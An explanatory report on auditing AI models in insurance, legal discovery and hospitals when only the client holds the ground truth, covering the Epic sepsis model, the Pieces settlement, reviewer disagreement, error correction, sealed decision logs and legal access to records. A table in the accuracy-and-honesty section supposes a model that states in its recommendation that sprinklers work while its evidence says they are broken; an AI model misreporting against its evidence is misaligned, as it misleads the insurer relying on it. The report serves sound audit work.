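# Auditing AI honesty and accuracy when only the client holds the ground truth

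## Why only the client can say whether the model was right

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model by someone with no stake in the result. Auditors can often work from public material, such as exam questions with known answers. This material is of limited use for auditing models that help insurers decide whom to insure, law firms decide which documents to hand over in a lawsuit, or hospitals decide which patients need a doctor soon. Whether one of those decisions was right depends on facts in the organisation's confidential files, and some of those facts do not exist until months or years after the decision.

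Such an audit involves a client, a vendor and an auditor. The client is the organisation that uses the model and holds the records showing whether it was right. The vendor is the company that supplies the model or the product built on it. The auditor assesses the model and is independent of both. The vendor knows how it trained and tested the model, but it usually doesn't see what happens to a case after the output leaves its software. The client sees the case before and after, such as an insurance application and the later claim, or a patient on admission and at discharge. The auditor starts with the vendor's published figures and whatever the client and vendor agree to show.

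A trial at the University of California, Davis Health shows how far a vendor's view of quality can differ from the client's. For two months in 2024, 31 physicians there used an AI scribe, software that listens to a clinic visit and drafts the doctor's note. The vendor could supply one measure of quality, the share of each draft that physicians kept. By that measure the drafts looked good. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left about 15% of the notes untouched. But a physician may leave a note untouched because it is accurate or because the next patient is waiting. So the physicians also checked 356 drafts against their own knowledge of the visit, usually on the same day. They found invented information in 41 drafts (11.5%) and, in 19 (5.3%), an error that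 could do serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes, an error that a reader who didn't know the patient would have had no reason to suspect.

A client may hold the records needed to check a model without ever having studied them. In a 2024 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators, 84% of large health insurers in 16 states used AI for some operational purpose. Yet many insurers do not document the accuracy of the models they deploy, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (2026). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, complained in Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* that insurers "haven't shared the information that would validate their claims"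 about the benefits of AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether a given insurer has poor results or has never measured them.

### Three decisions and who knows the answer

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to accept an applicant, and at what price. Suppose a model reads an application to insure a warehouse and recommends acceptance at the standard premium. One test is whether an experienced underwriter with the full file would have agreed. Another is whether claims from similar warehouses cost what the insurer assumed when setting the premium. The second test needs many policies, because whether one warehouse has a fire in a given year is partly chance. The insurer holds the inspection reports, the loss history and the pricing rules. It keeps the reports and loss history private to protect the applicant, and the pricing rules private to keep them from competitors. An underwriter could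 review the file within days, but claims take months or years to arrive, and the insurer never sees them if it rejects the applicant.

Suppose a law firm uses a model to sort a company's emails for a lawsuit. Under US rules, each side must generally hand over relevant documents the other side requests, but it may withhold privileged ones, chiefly confidential exchanges between lawyer and client about legal advice. The model marks an email from an executive to the company's lawyer as irrelevant. That is correct if the lawyers who know the case would agree or, in the last resort, if a judge would. Only the firm and the company have the email, and they have a legal reason not to share it, because showing a privileged document to an outsider can forfeit the privilege. A senior lawyer could settle the question in an afternoon, but a judge will rule on it only if the other side raises a challenge,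 perhaps a year later, and most documents never get a ruling.

The same firm may use the same model to draft a brief that cites an earlier case. Anyone with access to published court decisions can confirm that the cited case exists and that the quotation matches, but no outsider can confirm that the privileged email was relevant. In the other domains, too, outsiders can check only part of the work. A pharmacist anywhere can check whether a dose in a hospital summary is plausible, but needs the chart to know whether the patient received it. A model that does the public part perfectly may still do the private part badly, because looking up a citation and judging relevance are different tasks.

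The clinical example is a hospital model that warns staff when a patient is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. The warning is correct if the patient then develops sepsis. The evidence is in the patient's chart, which the hospital holds and cannot share freely under medical privacy law. The hospital learns the outcome within hours or by the end of the patient's stay. Other clinical predictions, such as whether a treated cancer will return, can take years to check.

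Ground truth is the fact or settled judgment that makes an output right or wrong. A label is the recorded verdict on one case, which the audit uses in place of ground truth. Examples are the senior lawyer's decision on the email, the diagnosis in the chart, and a patient's successful appeal against a refused claim. Labels can be wrong. The blind period is the time between a decision and its label. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, puts this delay at days to weeks for card fraud, where the cardholder's complaint supplies the label; months to years for insurance claims; and up to years for clinical predictions. The model keeps making decisions in the meantime. If it handles 1,000 applications a month and labels take eighteen months, the insurer has 18,000 decisions at any time that it cannot yet check.

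### Accuracy and honesty

A model is accurate when its outputs match the ground truth. It is honest when what it states matches what it believes, as shown by its other answers and the evidence it was given. "Believes" is shorthand here and implies nothing about whether the model has an inner life. If the documents given to a model support its answer to a neutral question, an auditor can treat that answer as the model's belief.

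A model can easily be honest without being accurate, or the reverse. In the warehouse example, suppose the model must state whether the sprinklers work, based on an inspector's report.

| | The statement is right | The statement is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is honest** | The report describes working sprinklers. The model states that they work, and they do. | The report describes working sprinklers. The model states that they work, but the inspector tested the building next door. |
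| **The model is dishonest** | The report describes broken sprinklers, and the model answers "broken" to a neutral question. In its recommendation it states that they work. The owner, as it happens, repaired them last week. | The report describes broken sprinklers, and the model answers "broken" to a neutral question. In its recommendation it states that they work. They are still broken. |

An accuracy score gives full marks to the lucky falsehood at the bottom left and none to the honest mistake at the top right. This is the wrong way round for the insurer. Better inspections would prevent the honest mistake, but the lucky falsehood comes from a model that departs from its evidence, and the next time it does so, the owner may not have made any repairs. An auditor can also test honesty without waiting for the label, by comparing the model's statements with its other answers and its evidence.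 The MASK benchmark, a public test, also separates honesty from accuracy by comparing models' statements under pressure with their answers to neutral questions. The auditor still needs the client, though, because the evidence is confidential.

### The Epic sepsis model

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong according to the labels. For a model that answers yes or no, a false positive is a "yes" where the right answer was "no", and a false negative is the reverse.

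*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the risk scores from Epic Systems' sepsis model with the records of 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre. At the time, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's electronic records software. The model updated each patient's score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Subtraction gives 843 correct alerts and 6,128 false positives. The false positives and missed cases together amount to an error rate of about 20% of all stays.

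That 20% is not very informative. A model that never raised an alert would have been useless, yet it would have made only 2,552 errors, a rate below 7%. Counting missed cases and false alerts separately is more informative. Epic's model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false.

Researchers usually summarise the performance of such a model with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but on the Michigan records it was 0.63.

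Most of the gap came from the labels. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, says in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model that learns from such labels can score well by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect. Singh did not say Epic had miscalculated, only that its definition had little clinical meaning. That seems fair. The vendor's figure measured something other than what hospitals cared about, and it took a hospital with time-stamped charts to find that out. The University of Michigan's follow-up, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had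 received tests or treatment. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations, so one client's answer may not hold for another.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals adapt to their own past records. This time the outside figures broadly support the vendor's. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, against Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. Each site analysed its own records and shared no patient data with the others. False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis.

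Even those labels can miss cases, because the study counted a patient as septic only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. A case that the model caught and the doctors missed would therefore count as a false alarm. Measured accuracy also depends on the definition of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. On the same 198,494 hospital visits, three established definitions of sepsis gave AUCs of 0.94, 0.89 and 0.85, and the number of septic patients ranged from 2,366 to 5,832. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, according to Epic.

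### The Pieces settlement

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' condition and treatment from their records. In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced a million summaries with a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%, a hallucination being a false or misleading statement that an AI model generates. The marketing that got the company into trouble in Texas put the rate below one in 100,000, a hundred times lower. The difference could have come from a better product, a narrower definition of "severe", or a stray percent sign, since the 2023 headline gave the rate as "<.001" without one. A hospital could not have told from the number which explanation was right.

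At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time when the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company in September 2024. Paxton's investigators had found that its metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals, according to *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement* (Texas Attorney General, 2024). The announcement did not include a corrected rate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figure and paid no penalty.

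The company described its method to Healthcare Dive. It picked summaries at random, a second AI model compared them with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviewed the flagged ones. The flagging step is the weak point, because if the physician sees only the flagged summaries, every error the second model misses counts as a correct summary, and the published error rate comes out too low by an unknown amount. Pieces also pointed out that the industry had no standard for classifying such errors. That is true, but it makes a figure given on its own harder to defend. The claimed rate is also so low that supporting it at the usual 95% confidence would take roughly 300,000 correctly graded summaries without one severe error.

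For the five years of the agreement, Pieces must explain what any accuracy figure in its advertising means and how it was calculated. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that Pieces may instead hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. That auditor would need the patients' charts. The hospitals sent them to Pieces, but an outsider would have to get permission to use them.

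Pieces could ask Texas to lift the order after one year. In September 2025, about when that year ran out, Smarter Technologies bought Pieces and launched SmarterNotes, which combines Pieces' note-writing software with hospital billing tools. By then Pieces had generated more than 10 million clinical documents. In the launch announcement, Smarter Technologies promised accurate notes and gave figures for revenue and time saved, but no error rate.

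## Agreeing what counts as a correct answer and sealing the records

The dispute over Pieces' error rate was hard to settle partly because nobody had defined a severe error in advance. An auditor can avoid this by getting the client and vendor to agree on a reference standard before anyone marks an output. A reference standard is the procedure that produces the labels, such as review by two experts or a search of the claims records. It has to specify what counts as one item, how serious each kind of error is, and whether reviewers judge the decision or its outcome. If the parties decide these points after seeing the scores, each will be tempted to choose whatever suits it.

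### The unit and the severity scale

The same errors can look rare or common depending on whether they are counted by sentence or by note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check 450 AI-written notes of primary care consultations sentence by sentence. Two doctors read each note and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. They found statements with no basis in the consultation in 191 of 12,999 sentences. They classed 84 of these, or 0.65% of all sentences, as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. But a doctor signs a whole note, and if each major error fell in a different note, 19% of the notes had one.

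Counting bad sentences also misses whatever the model left out. Asgari and colleagues therefore checked the transcripts too and found 286 major omissions, more than three times the number of major inventions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) accounted for omissions by assessing individual clinical actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, so the researchers could see which necessary actions were missing from a model's plan. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

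One decision may also contain several smaller answers. *Mission-Critical Evals at Scale* (Lovejoy, 2025) gives an example from Anterior, whose software helps US health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. A guideline asked whether the patient had had a brain scan "suspicious" for multiple sclerosis. The model found the relevant scan, which was consistent with the disease, and answered yes. But the patient already had a confirmed diagnosis, and in that guideline "suspicious" meant unconfirmed, so the right answer was no. Whether the insurer should have paid for the new scan being requested is a separate question, so an auditor who marked only the final approval could have missed the error.

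A severity scale needs both definitions and a rule for when raters disagree. Wu and colleagues' physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A model made a severe error if it recommended an action rated 1 or left out an action rated 9. Ratings of 2 and 8 made the error moderate, 3 and 7 made it mild, and anything from 4 to 6 counted as uncertain. If the three raters did not all call an error severe, it was downgraded to moderate. If each rater recognises 80% of the truly severe errors, and their slips are independent, all three will agree on only 51% of them. A two-out-of-three vote would keep 90%, but it would also produce more false findings of severe error. Either rule is defensible, but a vendor's severe-error rate under one is not comparable with a client's rate under the other.

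### Sound decisions with bad outcomes

A single outcome is weak evidence about the quality of a decision. Suppose a model recommends insuring a warehouse with working sprinklers, new wiring and no past losses, and lightning burns it down three months later. The recommendation was still sound. Suppose the model also recommends a warehouse whose inspection report describes broken sprinklers. If nothing happens for ten years, the insurer makes money, but the decision was still bad.

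Reviewers who know the outcome find it hard to ignore. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors of trainee doctors in Rotterdam to grade fictional cases out of ten. In one, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. Some supervisors read that the patient recovered on antibiotics, others that the patient had a clot and deteriorated. The trainee made the same oversight in both versions. Across the six cases, the average grade was 6.26 when the outcome was good and 5.25, below the Dutch pass mark of 6, when it was bad.

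Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit*, added a group of doctors who did not learn the outcome. In a case of abdominal pain, 84% of that group rated the care adequate, compared with 88% of doctors who read that the patient did well and 44% of those who read that the patient did badly. Good outcomes can also distort judgment. In a chest pain case that the researchers chose as an example of poor care, 8% of doctors rated the care adequate without knowing the outcome, compared with 24% of those who read that the patient did well. Only an excellently handled headache case got the same ratings regardless of outcome. So the bias was strongest in cases where the care was open to criticism, which is where an auditor most needs a reviewer's opinion.

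Reviewers judge the model's reasoning using only the file as it stood when the model made its decision. Someone else records the outcome as a separate label. Keeping the two separate also helps locate faults. If reviewers approve of the model's decisions but claims keep exceeding premiums, the fault may lie in the inspection reports or the insurer's own pricing rules.

### How much experts disagree

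Experts at the same insurance company can disagree much more than executives expect. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel prize in economics, and a colleague had underwriters at one insurer price identical policies. They divided the difference between two underwriters' premiums by the average of the two, a method Kahneman describes in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019). The median difference was 55%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, an example from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*, differ by that much. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median was 43%. The median guess of 828 executives had been 10%. A model that copied one underwriter perfectly would therefore look badly wrong if it were judged against a typical colleague's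 prices.

Lawyers disagree about relevance to a similar degree. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a test by the US law firm Redgrave on documents from the opioid industry. A senior expert marked 73 of 1,000 randomly chosen documents as relevant. Junior contract lawyers had marked about 124 of the same 1,000, and only 48 documents were on both lists. Agreement is usually measured by overlap, the number of documents on both lists divided by the number on either, which is 0.32 here. Earlier studies of professional reviewers found overlaps of 0.16 to 0.35. Even a single expert who marked the same documents twice reached only 0.60 to 0.81.

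This limits how high any score can be. A model that reproduced the contract lawyers' labels exactly would find only 66% of the documents the expert wanted. The generative AI tool in the Redgrave test, on its stricter setting, overlapped with the expert more (0.42) than the contract lawyers did. If Redgrave had used the contract lawyers' labels as ground truth, it would have marked the tool wrong on some documents where the tool agreed with the expert.

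How much medical experts agree depends heavily on the question. For *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 physicians rated 319 cases for adverse events, meaning harm from medical care. Their median kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.26. In *From risk classification to clinical action*, five experts read 20 cases of diabetic patients at risk of foot ulcers. All five agreed on every patient's level of risk and how often to screen, but they all agreed on whether and how to refer the patient in only 11 cases. They then settled their differences through discussion and froze the answers as a scoring key. Two other reviewers used the key to mark 100 AI answers and agreed on every referral.

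Settling the hard cases once, before scoring, makes the scoring more consistent but doesn't guarantee that the answer key is right. The experts had first split three to two on five of the 20 cases, and a model that gave the minority's answer would be marked wrong. The auditor should record those splits and report the score with and without the contested cases.

| Reference standard | For | Against |
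|---|---|---|
| One expert | Cheap, and ready within days | The label depends on which expert got the file, and nobody can tell how much |
| Two experts, with a senior expert to settle disputes | Catches individual slips and measures disagreement | At least twice the work, and mistakes that both experts make survive |
| Outcome record | Less dependent on a reviewer's opinion | Late or missing, partly a matter of luck, and still in need of a definition |

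Double review is the sensible default for most audits, with outcome records added as they arrive. The underwriting tests in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) worked this way, with experienced underwriters seeking consensus and a senior reviewer deciding the cases they could not agree on. But practice is uneven even in medicine. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets for testing AI that reads eye images. Of these, 17% had one labeller, 26% had two and 25% had three or more. The developers had not specified the number for the remaining third.

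Some of the single-grader studies in that review sought a second opinion only where the grader and the AI disagreed. This saves work but biases the results in the model's favor. Every disagreement already counts as a model error, so a second opinion can raise the model's score but not lower it, and cases where the grader and the model made the same mistake are never rechecked. Adjudicators should reopen cases when two human reviewers disagree, and should review them without seeing the model's answer.

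### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Even a careful reviewer will pass some wrong outputs and flag some correct ones. Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of correct outputs the reviewer passes. An auditor who knows both can use Rogan and Gladen's 1978 correction to calculate the true error rate from the observed one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for AI evaluation.

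The observed rate has two parts, real errors that the reviewer caught and correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly flagged:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose reviewers flag 4% of a model's outputs as wrong, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 98%. The true error rate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.68, or about 2.9%. The reviewers miss almost a third of the errors but still report too many, because they wrongly flag more outputs than they miss. In 10,000 outputs, they would catch about 206 of the 294 real errors and miss 88, but they would also wrongly flag 2% of the 9,706 correct outputs, or about 194.

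Because correct outputs are so numerous, the result depends heavily on specificity. At 97% specificity, the corrected rate would be 1.5%, and at 99% it would be 4.3%. The auditor therefore has to measure specificity well, usually by having a stricter panel mark some of the same outputs or by using seeded cases, whose answers the auditor already knows. Suppose the reviewers marked 2,000 outputs, and the auditor tested those reviewers on 500 outputs known to be correct and 100 known to be wrong. Lee and colleagues' formula, which accounts for chance variation in all three samples, gives the 2.9% estimate a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 5%.

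The correction can produce impossible rates when there are too few test cases. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), on models that recommend titles missing from a seller's catalogue, describes a film catalogue for which specificity was estimated from three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The correction also fails when a reviewer flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated reviewer passed a whole batch of an AI agent's work in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula turned the observed rate of zero into a corrected rate of zero or less. Sensitivity must also be measured in the same unit as the observed rate, so a sensitivity for whole documents cannot correct a rate per sentence.

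Reusing old figures after the vendor has changed the model is a less obvious danger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested such reuse with AI judges, models that mark another model's outputs. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, one judge's value was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Correcting both models' results with the same figures could make the better model look clearly worse. Human reviewers may have the same trouble if a new version makes subtler mistakes, so the auditor should retest them after each major update.

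### Logging and sealing each decision

Reviewers can judge a decision on the evidence available at the time only if somebody saved that evidence. Kumar and Cornacchio (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, warn that ordinary clinical records may not show how an AI output influenced a doctor. Kumar and Cornacchio, who work at the US advisory firm EisnerAmper, expect investigators to ask what information the system had, what it produced, how clinicians saw the output and how they responded. For an audit of accuracy and honesty, the client needs to log at least five things for each decision:

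- **Input:** everything the model received, including its instructions and any documents it looked up.
- **Output:** the full text or score, including the times when a warning system stayed silent. Without the silent cases nobody can count missed ones.
- **Stated confidence:** any probability or expression of certainty, so that the auditor can later check whether answers given at 90% are right about 90% of the time.
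- **Model version:** the exact version and settings, with the date and time. Results for Epic's first sepsis model, for example, say little about its second.
- **Human change:** what the employee altered and what the organisation finally did. Otherwise the model gets credit for an employee's correction, or blame for an employee's mistake.

The client holds this log, perhaps for years, and could edit it before the auditor arrives. A cryptographic hash makes such editing detectable. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. SHA-256 is also designed to make it infeasible to recover the file from the string, or to construct a second file with the same string.

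When the model makes a decision, the client's software adds a long random number to the log entry, computes the hash and sends only the hash to the auditor, who notes when it arrived. The client keeps the entry and the random number. Eighteen months later the client produces both, on its own premises if necessary, and the auditor computes the hash again. If anyone has changed "refer" to "discharge", or a confidence of 60% to 90%, the two hashes won't match. Many entries are short and predictable, so without the random number, somebody who held the hash could try likely entries until one matched and learn confidential details.

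A client could also delete an embarrassing entry or never log it. Including each entry's hash in the next entry makes deletion visible, because removing one breaks the chain. To find decisions that were never logged, the auditor can compare the number of entries with an independent count, such as the requests billed on the vendor's invoices. The parties should also hash the reference standard before scoring starts, and each label when a reviewer enters it, so that nobody can change the marking unnoticed after seeing the results.

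Hashing a record does not make it accurate. Kumar and Cornacchio describe a lawsuit, filed in November 2025, in which patients of the Californian hospital group Sharp HealthCare allege that its record templates included a statement that they had agreed to an AI scribe recording their visits, when nobody had asked them. If the allegation is right, hashing those records on the day would have preserved the false statement.

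### Checking the client's own labels

The client has a stake in which answers are labelled correct. A hospital that records a model's mistake may be creating evidence for a patient's lawyer. Vendor contracts often cap the vendor's liability, and Kumar and Cornacchio cite the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re as expecting courts to hold the organisation that used the AI responsible. An insurer accused of refusing valid claims would prefer its refusals to look correct, as would the manager who bought the system. But a client that wants a refund or a cheaper contract gains by finding errors. Reviewers who know what their employer hopes for can bias the labels without lying, by settling each doubtful case in the same direction.

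Blind re-review is the main test. The auditor samples cases the client has already labelled, removes the labels and outcomes, and gives the files to outside experts bound by confidentiality. Removing the labels keeps them from influencing the experts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* lists as a weakness of its own test that the labelling form displayed an AI judge's verdict, which pulls people towards that verdict.

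Some disagreement will be honest, as the underwriters and lawyers showed, so its direction is more informative than its amount. Suppose the experts re-review 200 cases and disagree with the client on 30. Ordinary differences of opinion would explain an even split, with the client more lenient in 15 cases and stricter in the other 15. But if the client was more lenient in 26 of the 30, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided less than once in 30,000 tries.

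But a lopsided result does not prove shading, because one set of reviewers may simply apply a stricter standard. In the Redgrave test, the contract lawyers marked as relevant about 76 documents that the expert rejected, while the expert marked as relevant only 25 that the lawyers rejected, and there was no sign of a motive. To tell which explanation is right, the auditor can include decisions that employees made without the model among those the client reviews. A client that is generally lenient will be lenient about both kinds. If it is lenient only about the model's decisions, or only about the claims now in court, the auditor has reason to ask why.

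Re-review can test a judgment but cannot show whether the file is complete, so the auditor traces labels to source documents, as financial auditors do with accounting entries. For a label of "no infection", the auditor looks for the laboratory's original result and its time stamp. For a label giving a claim's cost as $40,000, the auditor looks for a matching bank payment. Documents from outside the client, such as a court ruling or a laboratory report, are stronger evidence than the client's internal notes because the client would need someone else's help to alter them.

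The auditor should also trace from sources to labels, because checking only the labelled cases will never reveal the ones the client left out. For example, an insurer's list of "correct" refusals may check out and still omit every refusal that an outside appeal panel overturned. The auditor would find these omissions by starting from the panel's own list and looking for each case in the insurer's labels.

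## Obtaining the right to inspect confidential decisions

An auditor cannot trace labels to bank payments, laboratory results or appeal rulings without permission to read those records. Even a client that wants an audit can't simply open its files, because patients, customers and the vendor have legal rights over some of the contents. The usual obstacles are health privacy law, legal privilege, trade secrecy and contracts under which the vendor keeps no records. An auditor can normally overcome each one lawfully, but needs the client's consent first, because hardly any regulator currently requires an independent audit of accuracy.

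### Patient records

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds hospitals, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. It lets a hospital use records for its own operations, including quality assessment, so the hospital can commission an audit without patients' permission. The auditor signs a business associate agreement, a contract to protect the data, and the hospital shares only the minimum the audit requires. For a sepsis audit, that might mean test results, treatment times and alerts, but not home addresses.

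An auditor without such an agreement can work from de-identified records, which HIPAA does not cover. The hospital either removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all dates more specific than a year, or has a statistical expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Removing the dates would ruin a sepsis audit, which has to establish whether the alert came before the doctors ordered antibiotics. Replacing each date and time with the number of hours since admission usually solves this. Free-text notes are harder to de-identify, because a sentence about the mayor's car accident identifies the patient without giving a name.

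Reading charts on a hospital computer makes a leak less likely, but it still counts as disclosure, so an auditor who works on site needs the same agreement.

Most other insurers are outside HIPAA. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, protects their personal customers but lets insurers share information with auditors. A warehouse owner is a business customer, so who may see the file depends mainly on what the insurer promised the owner.

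### Privileged documents

Showing an outsider an email covered by attorney–client privilege can waive the privilege, which may allow the other side in a lawsuit to demand the email. Work-product protection, which covers material that lawyers prepare for a case, such as notes on strategy, is harder to lose. Lawyers usually lose it only by showing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it, so they can often safely show the material to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

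When documents are privileged, the law firm usually hires the auditor. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court held that privilege can extend to an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's affairs, much as it would to an interpreter. Courts apply this narrowly and generally require the outsider's help to be necessary for the legal advice. An audit of whether a model found the right emails for one lawsuit fits that description fairly well, but an audit to help the firm choose software does not. The privilege belongs to the company that the firm represents, so the firm needs the company's agreement. A federal judge can order in advance that disclosures connected with a lawsuit do not waive privilege in that case or any other, which gives the auditor a more secure legal basis than *Kovel* does.

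Hiring an auditor through lawyers does not guarantee that the audit report will stay confidential. After a 2019 data breach at Capital One, the bank's law firm engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate. A court in Virginia ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons anyway. A court could easily order the disclosure of a routine accuracy audit on the same grounds.

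Privilege also conflicts with publication, because an auditor who publishes an error rate cannot keep everything secret. The parties can plan two documents from the start, a confidential analysis of individual emails for the lawyers and a short report of totals for outsiders. They should take legal advice on the report, because publishing conclusions can sometimes expose the material behind them. The auditor can also avoid reading the emails. In that arrangement, the auditor chooses the sample and the outside lawyers who review it, and the firm engages those lawyers and passes on only their verdicts.

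### Trade secrets and zero data retention

The insurer's pricing rules and the vendor's model can both be trade secrets. US law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so the owner needs a confidentiality agreement before showing it to an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting only part of the audit team see especially sensitive material, on the owner's premises. The agreement should cover the pricing rules and the model's design but not the error rate. If the parties cannot agree on these terms, technical methods can let them test the model without showing each other their files.

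Under a zero-data-retention contract, the vendor deletes the client's inputs and the model's outputs as soon as it returns the answer, usually with exceptions for legal duties and suspected misuse. Hospitals and law firms like these contracts because nobody can steal or subpoena what the vendor no longer has. In 2025, for example, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect business customers with zero-retention agreements.

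For an audit, though, this leaves the client's decision log as the only record. If the client loses an entry, the vendor cannot replace it or help settle a dispute over what the model answered. The usual solution is for the client to keep the log on its own systems, which zero retention at the vendor allows. The auditor should run any new tests on real files through the client's existing account, so that the vendor deletes that data too. An auditor who used a personal account could leave patient records on the vendor's servers for weeks.

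### Who can require an audit

US insurance regulators have the broadest powers to inspect the decisions themselves, because they can already examine an insurer's files. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) issued a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, a text that each state can adopt. It calls for a written programme for managing AI and warns that regulators may ask insurers how they tested their models. It also encourages insurers to seek audit rights in vendor contracts where available.

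A newer NAIC document, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, gives examiners a standard set of questions. Twelve states began testing it in March 2026, some during regular examinations and others in separate inquiries, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that insurance trade groups heavily criticised the plan. The law firm Foley & Lardner warns in *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* that a state may make participation mandatory. Regulators planned to adopt a final version in November 2026.

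The fifth draft, in meeting papers from NAIC (2026), has questions about how the insurer tested each high-risk model for accuracy and when it last did so. But it has no field for the error rate and does not require an outsider to measure it. The insurer also sets the criteria for "high-risk", so it may not have to answer the detailed questions about a model it rates as moderate. Regulators keep the answers confidential. A determined examiner could still learn a lot, because each state can add questions and the answers may lead to a fuller examination.

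Some state rules go further. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers that use AI to review treatment requests to let the state inspect the software and to periodically review its accuracy. Colorado requires life, car and health insurers to manage the risk that their models discriminate unfairly, which is separate from whether the models are accurate. California will also require insurers to assess how AI could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026), but a solvent insurer can still refuse valid claims.

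US health regulators can each inspect only part of how AI is used in health care. The federal Medicare agency can audit the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, and it has set some standards for how they use AI to approve treatment. But Stanford HAI points out that the rules do not require plans to have a process for ensuring that they meet those standards. The Food and Drug Administration can inspect vendors whose software counts as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts some software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Neither agency routinely measures whether a hospital's model was right about that hospital's patients.

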